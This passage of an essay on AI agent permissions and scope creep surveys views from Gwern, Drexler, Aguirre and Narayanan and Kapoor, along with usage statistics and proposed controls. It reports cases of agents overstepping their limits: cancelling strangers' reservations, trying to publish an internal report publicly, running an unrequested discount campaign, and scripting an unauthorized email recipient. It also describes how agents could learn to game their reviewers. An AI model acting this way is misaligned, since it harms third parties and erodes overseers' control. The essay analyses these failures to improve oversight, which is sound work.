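Current products have moved toward Christiano's design, largely because of the burden he described. Claude Code's check predicts whether the user has authorized an action and rarely asks a person. The 132 actions that broke unstated rules resemble the barrels. They were obvious violations to anyone with the answer key, but the check had no access to the rules. Stating the scope, like letting the AI look into the barrel, removed most of the errors.

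Yudkowsky's deeper worry was that a system that seeks approval would find a proposal that a person would approve by mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000. A system that drafts 10,000 harmful proposals and can predict her answers will find about ten that she would approve, and it can submit one of those, so her low error rate on ordinary proposals offers no protection. Christiano agreed that something could go wrong if a system optimized its plans to seem unobjectionable, but he thought nobody should build such a system.

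Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an incentive to manipulate the user arises by default. If a system needs a user's cooperation to reach its goal, it does better when the user is easier to please or gives easier instructions. This applies whether the system asks the user what they want or predicts it, so keeping a person involved doesn't remove the incentive. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which removes one means of persuasion. But if developers train an agent by rewarding it for finishing tasks and getting its actions past a reviewer, it may learn to propose whatever the reviewer lets through, much as the model in the loan experiment learned to pass on nationality without triggering its monitor.

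## Why assignments keep getting wider

The methods described so far keep an agent within limits that somebody has chosen, but that person can widen the limits later. People often have good reasons to do this, because an agent with more freedom can finish bigger jobs with less supervision.

### Longer jobs need more permissions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.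 Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A client cannot list every step of a job that takes a professional most of a week, so she has to grant broad permissions. To produce a video, for example, an agent may have to install editing software, run code it has just written, download music and repeatedly overwrite its own files. Real freelance work often requires broader access than the projects in the index, which excludes work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results. For such work, an agent would need to send messages, open colleagues' files and keep its access for weeks. Someone who builds an online shop usually also gets a login to the client's hosting account.

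The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project and judged the finished files, not how the agent had made them. An agent could therefore succeed on the index after taking a step the client would not have allowed. A real client also often sees only the finished video, not the hours of work behind it.

*Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) describes a similar change inside companies, where AI systems have moved from supplying information to carrying out whole workflows with delegated authority.

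Users also widen an agent's authority to save themselves trouble. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

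Some of these sessions probably run in isolated test environments, where prompts protect very little. But employers also have a reason to want fewer interruptions. Among business customers who replaced prompts with Anthropic's automatic check, users submitted about 25% more code changes. Busier programmers may have been quicker to adopt the check, so it may not have caused the whole difference.

### What waiting for a person costs

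Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued in 2016 that competition would defeat proposals like Karnofsky's, in which an AI recommends actions and people carry them out. One reason is time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. In general, if approvals take up a fraction $h$ of a job and the rest of the job becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

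$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

Suppose an agent takes ten hours to do a job and spends one of them waiting for approvals. If the agent's own work becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, including the same hour of waiting. Removing the approvals would have saved 10% of the time before and would save 53% now. The user therefore has a much stronger reason to drop the approvals, even though they work as well as before.

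Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes like a misplaced click. A person in that position adds delay and errors but little judgment.

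The other reason is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to compute gets more out of the same computing power. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting wouldn't help, so Gwern concluded that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He accepted that regulation and fear of disasters might slow the shift to agents, but wrote that "the pressure will always be there".

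He was right that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives much the same explanation, that users want agents and building them makes business sense.

His argument is weaker as a prediction about scope. A system can choose its next experiment without access to a bank account. A trading program can place orders without approval and still have a fixed list of shares it may buy and a maximum loss. Software checks limits like these in a fraction of a second, so they barely slow a competitor down until a job needs more than they allow. Competition should therefore weaken approval requirements much faster than spending caps or narrow permissions.

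Armstrong made a related argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources she has. The tool is one of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to let it act on its own. This might not be explicit in the plan. Following the plan could lead her to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the tool becomes an agent in effect.

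A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. A tool with no hidden ambition could still suggest such an agent. If Emily asks a chatbot for the easiest way to keep her inbox tidy, connecting an agent to the inbox may be good advice. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The Claude Code figures fit this gradual change better than they fit a tool that plots its own release.

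### Many narrow services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a way to get broad results without giving any single system a broad goal. An AI system can provide a translation, a design or a piece of software as a service by performing a bounded task. Some services would develop new services, and agents would be one kind of product among many. Together, the services could eventually do everything people want from a very capable general agent.

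Drexler distinguishes a system's knowledge from its task. Some knowledge of law and medicine improves a translation system, but its task is still to translate text. His approach therefore avoids a difficulty with Bounded AI, whose designers have to keep certain knowledge or abilities out of the system. He argues that engineering design divides into subtasks that don't require an agent, and that human oversight is valuable there rather than an obstacle. He also thought competition gave companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

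He did not claim that this would remove the danger. He warned that people could use the services to build dangerous agents, among other risks, and he wanted more research on how to keep agent-like behavior from emerging in a collection of services. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* expands on the first risk, arguing that anyone who can build well-behaved general systems can probably build badly behaved agents with the same methods.

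So far, the market has favored general agents. The systems tested on the Remote Labor Index attempt whole projects, and few clients would want to divide a 29-hour project among dozens of services and assemble the results. However, an agent can divide the project itself and give each part to a helper with its own narrow permissions, so something like Drexler's services may still exist inside the product. These permissions keep the whole project within bounds only if somebody also limits how the parts combine.

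### How permitted steps become a project nobody approved

Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, observes that a person generally still had to decide what work to give AI systems even after they could work for hours, and that this is no longer always true. His main evidence is the break-in during OpenAI's hacking test, but an agent can also end up choosing its own work in an ordinary office.

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent why so few customers come back. For its regular duties, the agent may read orders, write reports, send newsletters and issue discount codes of up to 20%. It takes four steps:

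1. It reads a year of orders and finds 3,000 customers who have bought nothing for six months.
2. It reports that most of them left after one purchase, and drafts an email that might win them back.
3. To test the draft, it sends it to 300 of them with a 20% discount code.
4. The test goes well, so it sends the offer to the other 2,700.

If a tenth of the 3,000 customers use the code on an $80 order, the discounts cost the shop $300 \times \$16 = \$4{,}800$. The agent had permission for every operation it used, and each step followed sensibly from the one before, but the manager had only asked a question, and nobody had decided to run a sales campaign.

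*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025) describes the same problem, in which an agent uses tools that its permissions allow but that fall outside the intended scope of its task. It proposes that software inspect the meaning of the task before issuing an access token, and limit the token to what the task needs. In the shop, a token for answering the manager's question would cover orders and reports but not newsletters.

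A reviewer who compares each step only with the previous one would probably miss the problem. Let $T_0$ be the original task, $T_i$ the task after $i$ changes, and $d$ some measure of how different two tasks are. If the reviewer allows a difference of at most $\varepsilon$ each time, then after $n$ changes

$$d(T_0, T_n) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(T_{i-1}, T_i) \;\leq\; n\varepsilon.$$

After ten changes, the agent could be ten times as far from its assignment as the reviewer would have allowed in one step. The refund software avoided this by keeping a running total of the money. A task's purpose can't be totaled this way, so a reviewer has to compare each new step with the original request.

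*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) distinguishes this problem, a task-lineage failure, from a scope-identification failure, in which an agent misreads its scope. Emily's agent misread its scope when it treated a request for suggestions as permission to delete. In a task-lineage failure, the agent still has a legitimate goal, but its workarounds turn one task into another and take it beyond the authority it received for the original task.

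Soto argues that the two failures need different controls. A clearer instruction is the natural remedy for a misreading, and stating the scope greatly reduced errors in Yang and colleagues' tests of automatic checks. Clearer wording helps less when the later task did not exist when the user wrote the instruction. For these cases, Soto proposes that something outside the agent reauthorize it whenever the task changes materially. The agent shouldn't make this decision itself, because the next step may look to it like part of finishing the job.

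In the shop, the first such change comes at step 3, when the agent goes from explaining customers' behavior to contacting them. The software would hold the newsletter and tell the manager that her question had led to a discount offer for 300 people. If she agreed to the test, it would prompt her again before the full campaign. People stop reading prompts when there are too many, but two in a job with hundreds of actions are few enough to read properly.

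Anthropic reports a case of this kind from its own offices. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Sharing the report was a legitimate goal, but the workaround would have let anyone see it. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. A shop could require new authorization when the agent first contacts someone outside the company, first spends money or first uses a tool that the request gave it no reason to use. These rules would catch the campaign but miss a change that involved only reading, such as going from analyzing all orders to profiling one customer.

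Some changes are easier for software to detect, such as a reset or compression of an agent's context. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends treating either one as the start of a new session, with the system reloading the task and its permissions before the agent can use another tool. Zava cites an OpenAI incident report from October 17, 2026, about an agent that lost its context partway through a task, then took up an unrelated malicious email task. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing message but never ran them.

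An assignment can still grow when each expansion needs new approval. The manager may approve the campaign, then a second one, then a standing arrangement, but at least she knows that she is widening the job.

### An obedient system tempts its user

Yudkowsky's warning about moral hazard applies even when all the limits work. An owner has less reason to keep an obedient agent on small jobs than an unreliable one, and each success makes a larger task look safer.

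Limits on scope don't prevent the misuse of power that Yudkowsky warned about, because they only keep a system within what its principal has authorized. Read-only access stops Emily's agent from editing or deleting her messages, but Emily can change the setting whenever she likes.

Someone other than the user therefore has to control some of the limits. Anthropic's automatic check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company, and employers can add actions to that list. A user who wants to go ahead anyway has to switch to another mode or run the command herself. This makes an impulsive decision less likely, but it won't stop a determined user. The employer who writes the rules may also face the same temptation on a larger scale.

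### Legal limits or ordinary institutions

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to set limits that companies cannot remove. He locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A driverless taxi is autonomous but does one kind of job, while a program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at something narrow. Aguirre would encourage powerful tools that avoid the full combination, and he proposes four measures:

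- Developers would have to report the computing power they use to train and run AI systems.
- Governments would cap that computing power.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence. More limited systems would have a safe harbor from this liability.
- Regulation would become stricter as systems became more capable and dangerous.

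The safe harbor would give developers a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties. A limit that applied to every company would also weaken Gwern's argument, since no company would lose customers to a rival with fewer restrictions. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialized chips, though he says it would also take international coordination and political will.

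The limits would be hard to set. An agent that takes a client's brief and works alone for hours already has a good deal of autonomy and generality, and it now matches professionals on four projects in ten. The law would need a measurable threshold for each property, and companies would have a reason to stay just below those thresholds.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary institutions to provide most of the limits on AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They agree with Gwern that if a person must approve every action, the approval will usually become a formality or the system will lose to a less safe competitor. But they regard this as an extreme form of control, and list others, including audits, monitoring,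 least privilege, reversible actions and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls giving AI larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation". It predicts that the risks will act as a natural check, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, and it calls for regulation to strengthen that check. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025.

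This check depends on who bears the consequences of errors. A robotaxi company faces lawsuits and lost permits after a crash. But when the agent got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel strangers' reservations, the harm fell on those strangers, who had no say. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in many industries have neglected safety when they could push the harm onto others, but note that regulation later stopped companies from competing this way in areas such as food and mining. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

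Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aguirre largely about whether society can wait for accidents and then respond. They think it usually can, because AI will spread slowly through the uses where mistakes matter most. Aguirre thinks people could permanently lose control of a superhuman system. He adds that many of the risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted, since a few companies could use it to gain enormous power. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about obedient machines.

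Different findings would support each view:

| View | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Gwern: competition favors agents with more freedom | Companies that remove approvals win customers from those that keep them, even after accidents |
| Drexler: bounded services can provide broad results | Buyers get large projects done at a similar price from parts that each have narrow permissions |
| Aguirre: governments must forbid the dangerous combination | Permissions keep widening after serious accidents, or one failure does damage that nobody can repair |
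| Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary institutions can keep control | Companies, courts and regulators narrow permissions after accidents, and harm per job falls as use grows |

The evidence so far is mixed. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without prompts, which fits Gwern's prediction. But Anthropic and Railway have both responded in the ways Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Anthropic's automatic check sets aside the broadest standing rules while it is on, and Railway made deleted data recoverable after the PocketOS accident. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% shows how quickly abilities can improve, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is mainly about adoption. To test that forecast, researchers would need to know how many clients hire agents for such projects and what access they grant. Accidents that hurt people outside the contract would be especially informative, because companies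 would have the least commercial reason to narrow an agent's permissions after them.
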